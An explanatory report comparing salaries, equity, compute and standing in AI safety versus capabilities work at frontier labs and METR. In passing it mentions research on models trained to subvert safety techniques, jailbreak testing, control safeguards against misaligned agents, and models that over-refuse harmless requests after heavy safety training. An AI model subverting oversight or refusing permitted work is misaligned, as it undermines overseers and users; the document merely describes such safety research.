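# Pay, compute, prestige and career prospects in AI capabilities work compared with AI safety work

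## What is being compared when safety work is set against capabilities work?

Capabilities work is research and engineering that mainly aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) models able to do more, such as write longer programs, answer harder questions or run on less hardware. Safety work is research and engineering that mainly aims to keep models from causing harm, either through misuse or through behavior their developers didn't intend. Both require the same education in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, and many researchers could do either. The choice can affect a researcher's salary, company shares, access to computing power, professional reputation and career prospects. Measuring those differences requires first deciding which jobs count as capabilities or safety work and which employers to include.

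### The teams inside a frontier lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their central product is the large language model, a network of billions of adjustable numbers that reads and writes text. During pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model responds to questions and tasks. Other teams study the finished model, test it for dangerous abilities and design safeguards.

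The labs' job advertisements describe who does what in some detail, although employers write them to attract applicants and they list duties, not hours. The sample projects in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* include comparing how efficiently different network designs use computing power, preparing very large datasets, and spreading a single training job over thousands of GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. Some of the work is closer to operations than research. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* describes engineers who keep production training runs going, dealing with hardware faults, monitoring dashboards and on-call shifts, with evening and weekend work when a model launches. OpenAI's *Researcher, Training* describes a group that designs new architectures and scales them up, and its *RE/RS, Data Understanding (MM)* describes a team that filters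 the training data and removes duplicates.

A post-training researcher works on the version of the model that customers will use. In OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* role, the researcher pursues a research agenda to improve capability and performance, builds tests to track the improvement, debugs code and works closely with the product teams.

Alignment teams try to make a model do what people intend, including when nobody can easily check its answers. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* describes a job for someone who can turn a vague question about a model's behaviour into a hypothesis, build and run a test or an intervention, and decide what the result supports. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* gives examples of the work, such as training models to subvert the company's own safety techniques and measuring how well they succeed,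 or building tools to test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) explains that the equivalent group there also works on control, which means safeguards intended to hold even if an AI agent inside the company is misaligned.

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks work internally. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* compares the job to doing biology with home-made microscopes, or to working out what a computer program does from its binary code alone. A researcher might try an idea quickly on a toy network and then repeat it on a large one, looking for the components that represent a concept and the circuits that connect them.

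Preparedness is OpenAI's name for its work on extreme risks. The team described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* measures what new models can do, develops safeguards against misuse and misalignment, and maintains the company's preparedness framework, which it uses to set targets for those safeguards. Some of this work is not programming. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* describes someone who works out how an attacker might use a model in biology or computer security, forecasts how the risk will change, and explains to colleagues why an expensive precaution is worth having.

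Apart from the threat modeller, these people all spend their days writing code, running experiments on shared machines, reading the results and arguing about what to try next. Their skills overlap, which makes it meaningful to compare their pay and status.

### Why the border is blurred

Post-training does not divide cleanly into safety and capabilities work. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from those marks to predict which answers people will like. Further training then makes the original model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters favour correct, well-organised answers and mark down insults and bomb recipes, the same training run can make the model both more useful and better behaved.

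Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, see no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. They note that researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique and that it also makes systems more helpful to users. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and placed 39% of them under better use of human feedback, the category that contains RLHF and its proposed successors. Counting that category as capabilities research would reduce the number of safety papers by more than a third.

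The two aims can also conflict. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, even though it did worse on some standard language tests. According to the same survey, adding a little safety data to the training mix barely reduces a model's general ability, but adding too much makes the model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

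Newer experiments give mixed results on whether safety training conflicts with other abilities. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes an extra stage between pretraining and post-training that taught three small open models to reason about intentions and consequences. Attacks on them succeeded 72% to 81% less often than on the untreated base models, and their general ability rose. But in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), models trained on safety and helpfulness, in either order or at the same time, never found strategies that were both safe and helpful, although the training data contained some. Whether post-training serves one aim at the other's expense seems to depend on the model, the task and the data, and can't be determined from a job title.

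Employers' own descriptions also blur the line between safety and capabilities work. Anthropic, advertising for its post-training team, says that post-training is meant to enhance its models' "capabilities, alignment, and safety". OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* gives the goal of a group within the company's Safety Systems division as "safer, more capable base models". Researchers' motives cannot be the test, since Anthropic hopes that even applicants for ordinary pretraining work will have ambitious goals for AI safety. It makes sense to classify work by its main aim and to call a job that serves both aims a mixed role, as much post-training work does. If a survey or headcount assigns all post-training to one side, its totals depend on that choice.

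### Four kinds of employer

The main places where safety researchers work include AI labs, non-profit evaluators and government institutes. Lab teams have the closest access to frontier models, often before release, and can change how the company trains them. Non-profit evaluators, such as METR, examine the models from outside. METR measures what frontier models can do and has helped write standards for such tests. It also helped propose frontier safety policies, in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models and support outside research.

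Universities are the fourth place where safety work is done. Delaney and colleagues think interpretability suits them particularly well, because progress does not require the largest models and the results make publishable papers. Academic safety work is hard to count because much of the relevant research never uses the word "safety", according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours also guesses that academic posts pay less than those in labs and non-profits.

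Capabilities researchers also work in universities, but they have a stronger reason than safety researchers to work in companies. Delaney and colleagues describe frontier developers as firms whose models need computation worth tens of millions of dollars to train, and few other employers can spend that much. The two groups may well be spread differently across employers, which matters a good deal in comparisons of their average pay.

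### What a pay package contains

Base salary is the fixed annual amount. Employers often publish the lowest and highest base salary for a job, called the posted band. A bonus comes on top, usually as a percentage of salary and often tied to performance. Google DeepMind's safety job advertisement gives a salary range and a 15% bonus target, and lists "equity" and "benefits" without figures.

Equity means company shares, or rights to receive them, and an award of them is an equity grant. The grant vests, meaning that the employee gains ownership of it gradually, on a schedule. For example, if a grant of shares worth $400,000 vests evenly over four years, someone who leaves after two years keeps half the shares and normally forfeits the rest. Under such terms, a researcher who moves from a capabilities team to a safety team at the same company can keep vesting, but one who leaves for a university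 cannot.

The practical value of a vested share depends on whether its owner can sell it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is publicly traded, so its employees can easily sell their vested shares. Employees of a private company generally have to wait until it goes public or arranges a sale to investors, often called a tender offer. The price in such a sale is fixed in advance, and there is sometimes a limit on how much each person may sell. Until then, the value of a grant is an estimate, usually based on what investors last paid.

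These differences limit what we can conclude from a posted salary band. OpenAI promises "generous equity" and a performance bonus for eligible staff in its alignment advertisement. It uses the same words in its advertisement for the team that trains its large models, and neither advertisement gives an amount. Two researchers with identical salaries could therefore receive very different equity and bonuses.

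### Standing and its five indicators

The comparison covers standing as well as money. Standing here means the position of safety staff in an organisation, and five indicators give some idea of it. The reporting line is the chain of managers between a safety team and the chief executive or board. Headcount is the number of people who do safety work, best read next to the number who do capabilities work. Compute is the processing power safety staff can use, and a compute share means little unless one knows whether the total covers research only or also the machines that serve customers. The power to delay a model is the authority to hold back its training or release until it meets a safety condition. Job security is the likelihood that safety staff keep their jobs when priorities change or when they bring bad news.

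Different measures of safety work's standing within a lab can move in opposite directions. If a lab doubles its safety team while its capabilities teams grow fourfold, the safety team has grown but is smaller relative to the capabilities teams. If the company breaks up a central safety group and moves its members into product teams, they lose the senior manager who spoke for them but keep their jobs, and they may gain more say over what ships. A new rule that no model is released without passing a danger test strengthens the people who run the test but may do nothing for colleagues studying problems several years away. Compute is also hard to compare because projects need such different amounts. An interpretability researcher can learn something from a toy network, while a team that retrains large models cannot start without thousands of chips.

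Formal job descriptions only partly show how safety and capabilities roles differ. OpenAI gives its Preparedness team the job of setting targets for safeguards and "partnering with other staff" to reach them. This gives the team influence, but the advertisement mentions no authority to stop a release. The OpenAI advertisements for alignment and for model training show no difference in job security, since both describe at-will employment, which in the United States lets an employer dismiss someone at any time for almost any lawful reason. Any difference in security therefore has to be found in how companies treat their teams, for instance in the dissolutions and departures at OpenAI since 2023.

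### Two kinds of pay gap

The claim that safety researchers earn less can mean two things. It can mean that they earn less than capabilities staff of the same seniority at the same employer, which is a like-for-like gap. It can also mean that their average pay is lower because the two groups work for different employers or at different levels, which is a composition effect.

Average pay can differ widely between capabilities and safety research even if each employer pays both the same. In an invented example, labs pay every researcher $1,000,000 a year and universities pay every researcher $150,000, whatever the subject. If 80% of capabilities researchers and 40% of safety researchers work in labs, and the rest work in universities, average pay is $830,000 for capabilities researchers and $490,000 for safety researchers.

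| Invented figures | In labs, at $1,000,000 | In universities, at $150,000 | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researchers | 80% | 20% | $830,000 |
| Safety researchers | 40% | 60% | $490,000 |

Average pay is 41% lower in safety work than in capabilities work, even though each employer pays the two groups the same. The whole gap arises because a larger share of safety staff work for lower-paying employers.

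The 41% gap reflects a real loss for some researchers. A researcher with two offers from the same lab can ignore it, but one whose only safety offer comes from a university would give up $850,000 a year, even though the university treats all its staff alike. Averages can also hide a pay gap within labs. If the imaginary labs paid safety staff only $900,000, a tenth less than capabilities staff, but 95% of safety researchers worked in labs, the safety average would be $862,500, which is higher than the capabilities average.

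A fair pay comparison has to hold both employer and seniority fixed, but comparing posted pay bands within one company fixes only the employer. For its work on frontier risks, OpenAI prefers candidates with at least four years of research engineering and two in AI safety. For its training team, it doesn't specify a number of years but looks for people who have already contributed to major training runs. Two pay bands from the same company may therefore cover people at quite different points in their careers.

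## Do safety researchers earn lower salaries than capabilities researchers?

Some safety researchers do earn less, judging by advertised salaries. In 2026 OpenAI posted a higher maximum salary for one of its post-training jobs than for any of its alignment jobs, and Anthropic posted much higher salaries for reinforcement learning than for alignment. But other safety jobs at the two companies had the same advertised salary ranges as capabilities or mixed roles, and METR, a non-profit, advertised salaries close to those the labs offer alignment researchers.

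### Posted bands at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI recruits separately for each of its several safety research teams. *Researcher, Misalignment Research* is an advertisement for a senior researcher who builds realistic demonstrations of how an AI system could go wrong and turns them into repeatable tests. *Researcher, Alignment Science* covers work such as training models to report honestly where their earlier answers fell short, and *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* covers systems that monitor what AI agents do. The capabilities jobs available for comparison are in post-training. They include the general post-training role and *Researcher, Agent Post-Training* (2026), which is for the team that trains the final versions of the models in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

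Anthropic's capabilities jobs are in pretraining and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) is for people who design coding tasks and reward signals so that models get better at writing, testing and shipping software. *Research Engineer, Universes* covers long tasks in realistic settings, and *Research Engineer, RL Engineering* (2025) covers the systems on which other researchers run their training. *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) and *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training* (2026) are more general advertisements. Anthropic (2026) was also recruiting in July for production post-training, a mixed role.

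The table shows when each band was online. Some of the Anthropic bands come from copies on job sites, but the reinforcement learning band on Anthropic's own job board in August matches the copies from earlier in the year.

| Employer | Role | Kind of work | Date | Posted band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alignment | Safety | 2026 | $295,000–500,000 |
| OpenAI | Pretraining Safety | Safety | June 2026 | $295,000–445,000 |
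| OpenAI | Misalignment Research | Safety | June 2026 | $295,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI | Alignment Science | Safety | June 2026 | $250,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI | Alignment Oversight | Safety | June 2026 | $250,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI | Post-Training | Mixed | June 2026 | $295,000–555,000 |
| OpenAI | Agent Post-Training | Mixed | April 2026 | $295,000–445,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment Science | Safety | January 2026 | $315,000–340,000 |
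| Anthropic | Interpretability | Safety | January 2026 | $340,000–425,000 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining | Capabilities | January 2026 | $340,000–425,000 |
| Anthropic | Universes | Capabilities | January 2026 | $500,000–850,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment Science | Safety | March 2026 | $350,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning | Capabilities | March 2026 | $500,000–850,000 |
| Anthropic | Interpretability | Safety | Spring 2026 | $350,000–850,000 |
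| Anthropic | Pretraining | Capabilities | April 2026 | $350,000–850,000 |
| Anthropic | Production post-training | Mixed | July 2026 | $350,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic | Code reinforcement learning | Capabilities | August 2026 | $500,000–850,000 |

OpenAI's highest maximum salary is $555,000, for the general post-training role. The maximum for Alignment is 10% lower, and the maximum for the other four safety roles is 20% lower. The gap isn't necessarily a penalty for safety work, because the maximum for Agent Post-Training is also $445,000, and its researchers work on models with hundreds of millions of users. Both comparison roles are in post-training, so these salary bands don't show what OpenAI pays the people who pretrain its models.

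Seniority doesn't obviously explain the difference. OpenAI's Misalignment Research role is for a senior researcher who can mentor others and has at least four years' experience in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), security research or a related field. Its general post-training role lists no minimum years of experience, yet its maximum salary is $110,000 higher. This is the best sign of a like-for-like gap at OpenAI, but it is a weak one because both roles start at $295,000 and the maximum matters only to someone who could get close to it.

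Two of the safety roles, Alignment Science and Alignment Oversight, start lower, at $250,000. Remote work doesn't seem to explain the lower minimum, because Alignment Oversight is a San Francisco job, though OpenAI will consider exceptional remote candidates for Alignment Science. Perhaps these teams are more willing to hire people early in their careers. For Alignment Science, at least, OpenAI accepts success in mathematics contests or competitive programming as evidence of ability.

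Anthropic's bands are further apart. On 13 June 2026 the same job feed advertised its Alignment Science role at $350,000–500,000, *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* at $350,000–850,000, and *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)* at $500,000–850,000. An alignment researcher at the top of their band would earn the same as a reinforcement learning researcher at the bottom of theirs. The midpoint of the alignment band, $425,000, is 37% below the midpoint of the reinforcement learning band, $675,000.

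But some safety researchers at Anthropic have the same salary band as capabilities researchers. The bands for interpretability and pretraining matched in January and again in the spring, by which time the maximum for both had risen to $850,000. That is $350,000 more than the maximum for alignment, which is also safety work. Working close to the product does not seem to bring a higher salary. Production post-training engineers prepare the models that customers use and may have to deal with incidents at weekends, but they have the same band as alignment researchers.

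### Whether Anthropic has one pay scale or several

The alignment band ends at $500,000, where the reinforcement learning band begins, and together they cover exactly the $350,000–850,000 that Anthropic posts for pretraining and interpretability. The company may have a single pay scale for researchers and hire alignment researchers on the lower part, reinforcement learning researchers on the upper part, and pretraining and interpretability researchers at every level. An alignment researcher and a reinforcement learning researcher at the same level would then earn the same salary.

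The job requirements give this idea mixed support. For the Universes team, Anthropic looks for good research taste or senior technical experience, which fits a pay band that starts at $500,000. Anthropic also says in its newer advertisements that the years of experience it requires depend on the job's internal level. But the band for RL Engineering also starts at $500,000, and there Anthropic looks for four or more years of software engineering and a wish to learn more about machine learning research, which are modest requirements for a job on the upper part of a research pay scale. Anthropic may simply pay more for reinforcement learning skills at every level. Someone with offers from both teams could find out by asking which level each offer is for.

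Even if a company uses a single pay scale, average pay could differ widely between teams. Suppose that everyone on the lower part of the scale earns $425,000 and everyone on the upper part earns $675,000, whatever their team. If all the reinforcement learning researchers but only 30% of the alignment researchers are on the upper part, the alignment average is $500,000, which is 26% less than the reinforcement learning average. Researchers at the same level earn the same in this example, so the whole gap comes from the teams' different mixes of seniority.

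### How quickly the bands change

Anthropic's salary band for Alignment Science was $280,000–625,000 in early 2025, $315,000–340,000 by 9 January 2026 and $350,000–500,000 on 6 March. The company was probably recruiting at different levels, since it is unlikely to have nearly halved what it would pay its best alignment researchers and then partly reversed the cut within two months. The January band is only $25,000 wide and may well cover a single level.

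The maximum of the pretraining band also rose, doubling from $425,000 in January to $850,000 in April. In January it was 25% above the alignment maximum, and by the spring it was 70% above. Comparisons between different months can therefore mislead. For example, the March maximum for reinforcement learning is 2.5 times the January maximum for alignment, but only 1.7 times the alignment maximum posted on the same day in March.

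In January, Anthropic described the alignment and pretraining figures as "expected base compensation", while its newer advertisements give an "annual compensation range". The new wording probably doesn't explain the higher maximum for pretraining, because the figures still appear under the heading "Annual Salary", and Anthropic says that ranges for sales jobs include commissions and bonuses, which implies that ranges for research jobs don't.

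### What posted bands leave out

A researcher's salary can fall anywhere within the posted band. Based on the June figures, an alignment researcher at Anthropic might earn the same as a reinforcement learning researcher or up to $500,000 less. An alignment researcher at OpenAI might earn anywhere from $260,000 less to $205,000 more than a colleague in general post-training. The bands don't show how many people an employer hires at each level.

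Employers can also pay outside their advertised salary bands. METR's listing for *Member of Technical Staff, Research* gives a range of $250,000–450,000, but METR is open to paying much more for very experienced and exceptional researchers. The labs may do the same without advertising it. OpenAI says that base pay may vary with location, knowledge, skills and experience, and it reserves the right to change pay at any time. OpenAI's bands also exclude bonuses and equity grants, which could widen or cancel out a salary gap.

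Self-reported salaries could fill part of this gap, but no public dataset appears to separate a lab's safety researchers from its capabilities researchers. A useful dataset would need to record each person's team, level and start date. Company and job title alone would not distinguish the two groups, because labs use titles such as "research engineer" for both.

Seniority also makes pay hard to compare at Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Research Scientist, DeepMind* (2026), a job listing posted in April, gives a base salary of $147,000–211,000, plus a bonus and equity. The job requires a PhD or equivalent experience and at least one paper submitted for publication, and the company prefers candidates with two years of coding and one year of leading research. Google sets its ranges by role, level and location, so without a safety job at the same level and location to compare, it is unknown whether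 safety researchers there earn more or less.

Base salary can vary a lot between labs. Most of the OpenAI bands start at $295,000, which is $84,000 above the maximum of the Google DeepMind band. A safety researcher at OpenAI could therefore have a much higher base salary than a researcher in this Google DeepMind job. That wouldn't mean safety work pays better, since the jobs may be at different levels and the two companies may divide pay differently between salary, bonus and shares.

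### Pay and hiring at METR

Both ends of METR's advertised salary range rose by more than 80% between April 2025 and March 2026, although some of the increase may reflect more senior jobs. In an older hiring post, METR described its pay as competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area, "excluding equity". An advertisement online in April 2025 gave a range of $158,000–276,000. By December, *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* offered $250,000–450,000, and *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), posted in March, offered $285,548–503,116.

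METR now promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, and the posted salary bands for safety research support this. METR's March band is almost the same as OpenAI's Alignment band. It starts lower than Anthropic's Alignment Science band but has a slightly higher maximum. METR also matches employees' retirement contributions up to 8% of salary, but as a non-profit it has no shares to give them. It also can't match Anthropic's salaries for reinforcement learning, which start roughly where METR's band ends.

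Higher salaries have not solved METR's hiring problem. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. In the older hiring post, METR had already named a lack of staff with substantial machine learning research experience as the main bottleneck in its work testing whether AI can do AI research. By December 2025, it was offering $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate for its senior research job.

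The shortage doesn't prove that METR pays too little. Few applicants may meet its standard, since its selection process can include a coding test, a take-home task, several interviews and a trial of about two days in the office. Or suitable people may prefer jobs that come with shares. Barnes's statement suggests that a lack of funds isn't keeping METR small.

### Changing team and changing employer

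These figures can be used to roughly separate the salary a researcher loses by moving into safety work from the salary lost by leaving a lab. For a reinforcement learning researcher at Anthropic who is thinking of joining METR, the midpoint of the salary band is $675,000 in the current job, $425,000 for alignment work at Anthropic and about $394,000 at METR. Moving to METR would lower the midpoint by about $281,000, while moving to Anthropic's alignment team would lower it by $250,000, or 89% of that amount.

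| Job | Midpoint of posted band | Difference from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning at Anthropic | $675,000 | – |
| Alignment Science at Anthropic | $425,000 | –$250,000 |
| Research at METR | $394,000 | –$281,000 |

The $250,000 figure is a useful upper estimate of the like-for-like gap only if the midpoints of the two Anthropic bands represent people of equal seniority. If Anthropic has a single pay scale, a researcher who changed teams and kept the same level would lose no salary. The gap is also different for other jobs. A pretraining researcher who moved to interpretability at Anthropic would stay on the same band, and an alignment researcher who left OpenAI for METR would move to a band with a midpoint less than 1% lower.

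METR is only one employer, and its salaries don't show what smaller non-profits or government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute pay. 80,000 Hours guesses that academic posts pay less than labs and non-profits, which is plausible given salary bands that reach $500,000. A capabilities researcher who took an academic post would presumably face a similar cut, so any effect on average pay would come from a difference in the share of safety and capabilities researchers who work in academia.

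## Who gains most from company shares and very large offers?

People who joined a successful lab early gain most from shares, and some of them are safety researchers. Staff at non-profits such as METR gain nothing this way. However, the best-known people recruited with very large offers in 2025 had worked on capabilities. Job advertisements don't give the size of equity grants, so applicants may not know if safety staff receive smaller grants than capabilities staff.

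### How shares come to outweigh salary

Suppose an employer promises a new researcher $1 million in equity and converts it into shares at the current price. The researcher is then owed a fixed number of shares, whose value rises and falls with the company's. Unlike a salary, the grant doubles in value if the company does.

At OpenAI, equity is worth more than salary even before any rise in the share price. Its roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock compensation in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation reported by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. That is three times the highest salary OpenAI posted for its Alignment role in 2026. The Journal compared OpenAI with 18 other companies in the year before each went public. OpenAI's average was 34 times that of similar technology companies and about seven times that of Google, which came second.

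The OpenAI average covers managers, engineers and researchers together, and a few enormous awards could raise it a lot. If 100 people had received $20 million each, the other 3,900 would have averaged about $1 million. The average also doesn't separate safety staff from capabilities staff. Still, the salary gap is small compared with average stock compensation. The top of OpenAI's Alignment salary band is $55,000 below the top of its general post-training band, and a 4% difference in an average year's stock compensation would be enough to cancel or double that gap.

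### What Anthropic's listing was worth to its staff

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It gives its staff stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units (RSUs), which turn into shares once certain conditions are met. Most of the RSUs have two conditions, four years' service and the public offering, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

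Anthropic recorded $1.2 billion in stock compensation for 2025 and $2.2 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $286 million in the first half of 2025. These totals exclude the RSUs because, under accounting rules, Anthropic could not count them until the offering was probable. According to NDTV Profit, the company still had $26.8 billion of equity costs to record at the end of June, including $23.7 billion for RSUs. The $26.8 billion works out to about $5 million for each of the 5,300 people who worked there at the end of September.

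Even this understates what staff stand to gain, because the accounting cost is based largely on what awards were worth when Anthropic made them, and the share price has since risen steeply. It was $17.66 at the end of 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). In April 2026, some current and former employees could sell shares at $25.91 in a tender offer (International Business Times UK, *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*). The public offering price was $83, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion including employee equity (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The shares ended their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

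The table applies those prices to three imaginary researchers who each receive $1 million in RSUs, but at different times.

| Share price at the time of the grant | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17.66 (end of 2025) | 56,600 | $4.70 million | $5.49 million |
| $25.91 (April 2026) | 38,600 | $3.20 million | $3.74 million |
| $83 (November 2026) | 12,000 | $1.00 million | $1.17 million |

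A researcher with a grant from the end of 2025 has 4.7 times as many shares as one whose grant was worth the same but was made at the offering price. Few plausible differences between teams would matter as much as joining those eleven months earlier. A safety researcher who joined at the end of 2025 would have more shares than a capabilities researcher who joined at the offering with a grant worth four times as much.

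Company-wide averages are misleading for the same reason. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* multiplied all the outstanding options and RSUs by $83, divided the result by the number of employees and got nearly $44 million each. Subtracting what staff must pay to exercise their options lowers that by only about $1 million. But Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least 82% of its present staff joined later, and most of them probably hold far less than the average.

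Some early winners are not researchers. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options in 2024 at $1.30 a share, according to Financial Express. If they all vest, they will be worth more than $1.1 billion at the offering price.

The shares held by Anthropic's founders allow a rare direct comparison between safety and capabilities. Christopher Olah is best known for interpretability, while Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish are known for building and scaling up large models. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists Olah with 242.9 million shares and the other three with between 242.4 million and 244.2 million each. Olah's stake was worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Founders often divide a company almost equally, though, so their similar stakes are weak evidence of how Anthropic treats the alignment researchers it hires now.

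Employees can't turn all of this into cash at once. According to International Business Times UK, eligible holders could sell or transfer up to 10% of the covered shares on the first trading day and a further 35% after Anthropic publishes its 2026 annual results. They may also owe tax, and the share price could fall before they can sell.

### Two equal grants at OpenAI

OpenAI is still a private company. In March 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, whose headline figures are in Singapore dollars. Suppose two colleagues, one in safety and one in capabilities, each received a $1 million grant at that valuation. By the autumn OpenAI was seeking money at about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation each grant would have been worth:

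$1,000,000 × 1,400 ÷ 852 ≈ $1.64 million

OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, short of $1.4 trillion. It had hoped to raise at least $30 billion but cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, and it received the first $11 billion in early November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). By 12 November it had raised $15 billion at the same valuation, according to a CNBC report relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). At that valuation, each grant was worth about $1.47 million.

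The true figure is a little lower because issuing new shares dilutes existing ones, making each a smaller fraction of the company. If the $1.25 trillion includes the new money, selling $15 billion of shares would reduce the value of each grant to about $1.45 million. Shares issued to new staff would reduce it further.

Both colleagues gain about the same amount on paper, $450,000 or more. The rise creates a gap between them and someone at METR, whose salary doesn't depend on OpenAI's valuation. In just over seven months, each OpenAI grant gained more than a year's salary at the $394,000 midpoint of METR's band. Rising share prices therefore widen the composition effect, because they reward people at labs but not people at non-profits, government institutes or universities.

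If the first grants are unequal, the company's growth also widens the dollar gap inside the lab, although the percentage gap stays the same. A capabilities researcher who began with $1.2 million would be $200,000 ahead of a safety colleague in March and about $293,000 ahead in November.

OpenAI employees may have to wait to sell their shares. Nairametrics reports that the company has delayed its plans to go public, so they would depend on tender offers, whereas Anthropic employees now have a public market for their shares.

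### Meta's offers

During 2025 the largest technology companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes more than a billion, to attract leading AI experts from their rivals, according to Antena 3. Meta's offers drew the most attention. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) mentions $100 million packages that Meta allegedly offered to top OpenAI researchers. An offer may not lead to a signed contract, and a package may be spread over several years.

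Meta's best-known recruits that summer had built models. Shengjia Zhao helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Jack Rae led pretraining work on Google's Gemini models. That doesn't prove that either received $100 million. Meta also paid about $14 billion in a deal with Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's AI work. That payment was for a business, so it is a poor guide to what an employed researcher can earn.

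It is harder to establish whether any safety researcher received a comparable offer. Neither Epoch AI nor Antena 3 mentions one, but neither set out to list the recipients. The recruits' backgrounds suggest that Meta mainly wanted people who could improve its models quickly, which would have put most safety researchers at a disadvantage. That preference would not exclude someone who had worked on both capabilities and safety, such as a specialist in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

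Pay on this scale doesn't always keep people. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left to start his own company a few months after Wang arrived. In Antena 3's view, both men could have earned hundreds of millions of dollars at Meta, but pay probably wouldn't have repaired their relationship.

### Why a few researchers earn so much

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, argues that even a small advantage in ability could leave a few researchers earning over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, through what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. It thinks a $100 million offer is therefore not fully explained by the person being a hundred times better than a colleague on $1 million.

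The effect needs two conditions. First, one person's work must reach a very large market. A singer's recording can reach any number of listeners, so a slight preference for one singer over another is worth a great deal. A plumber, by contrast, can mend only one sink at a time. Second, employers must be unable to make up for lower quality by hiring more people, just as two slower sprinters can't combine their times to beat Usain Bolt.

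Epoch AI thinks AI research meets both conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, served by a handful of models, so a single improvement can reach all of those users. And because computing power limits how many experiments a lab can run, the lab needs people who choose the right ones. Epoch AI imagines a lab with enough computing power to run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of them, and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two insights.

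Competition between labs could push offers to top researchers even higher. Epoch AI says automating much of human labour could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. If winning is worth $10 trillion to a company, raising its chance of winning by one in a million is worth $10 million. Top researchers are also valuable because they may know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and because many of them manage teams.

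This account of the market is plausible but largely unmeasured. Epoch AI knows of no good way to quantify a researcher's quality, so it can't say how much of the pay gap comes from talent and how much from the superstar effect. Labs may also overestimate how much a famous researcher will achieve.

### Whether safety work has superstars too

The first condition, reach, seems to hold for safety work. A better way to stop a model from deceiving its users can protect everyone who uses that model, just as a better training method can improve the model for everyone. The safety method may reach further, because other labs can adopt it. The labs publish a good deal of their safety research, including the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues collected.

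Pay depends on how much of the benefit of the work the employer keeps. A lab can charge customers for making its model better at programming, but when it makes a catastrophe less likely, nearly all the benefit goes to people who will never pay for it. Publishing a safety method also gives it to competitors for free, so a safety researcher knows fewer secrets that a rival would pay for. I therefore wouldn't expect safety and capabilities researchers to be paid equally, even if their talent and the reach of their work were equal.

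In some kinds of safety work, an exceptional researcher may also be easier to replace with several good ones. Ten people attacking a model in different ways will probably find more weaknesses than one brilliant attacker. Interpretability researchers can start with toy networks, so a shortage of chips limits the number of useful people less than it does in pretraining. The argument is weaker for alignment teams that retrain large models, because those teams can also run only a few big experiments and need someone who can tell which are worth running.

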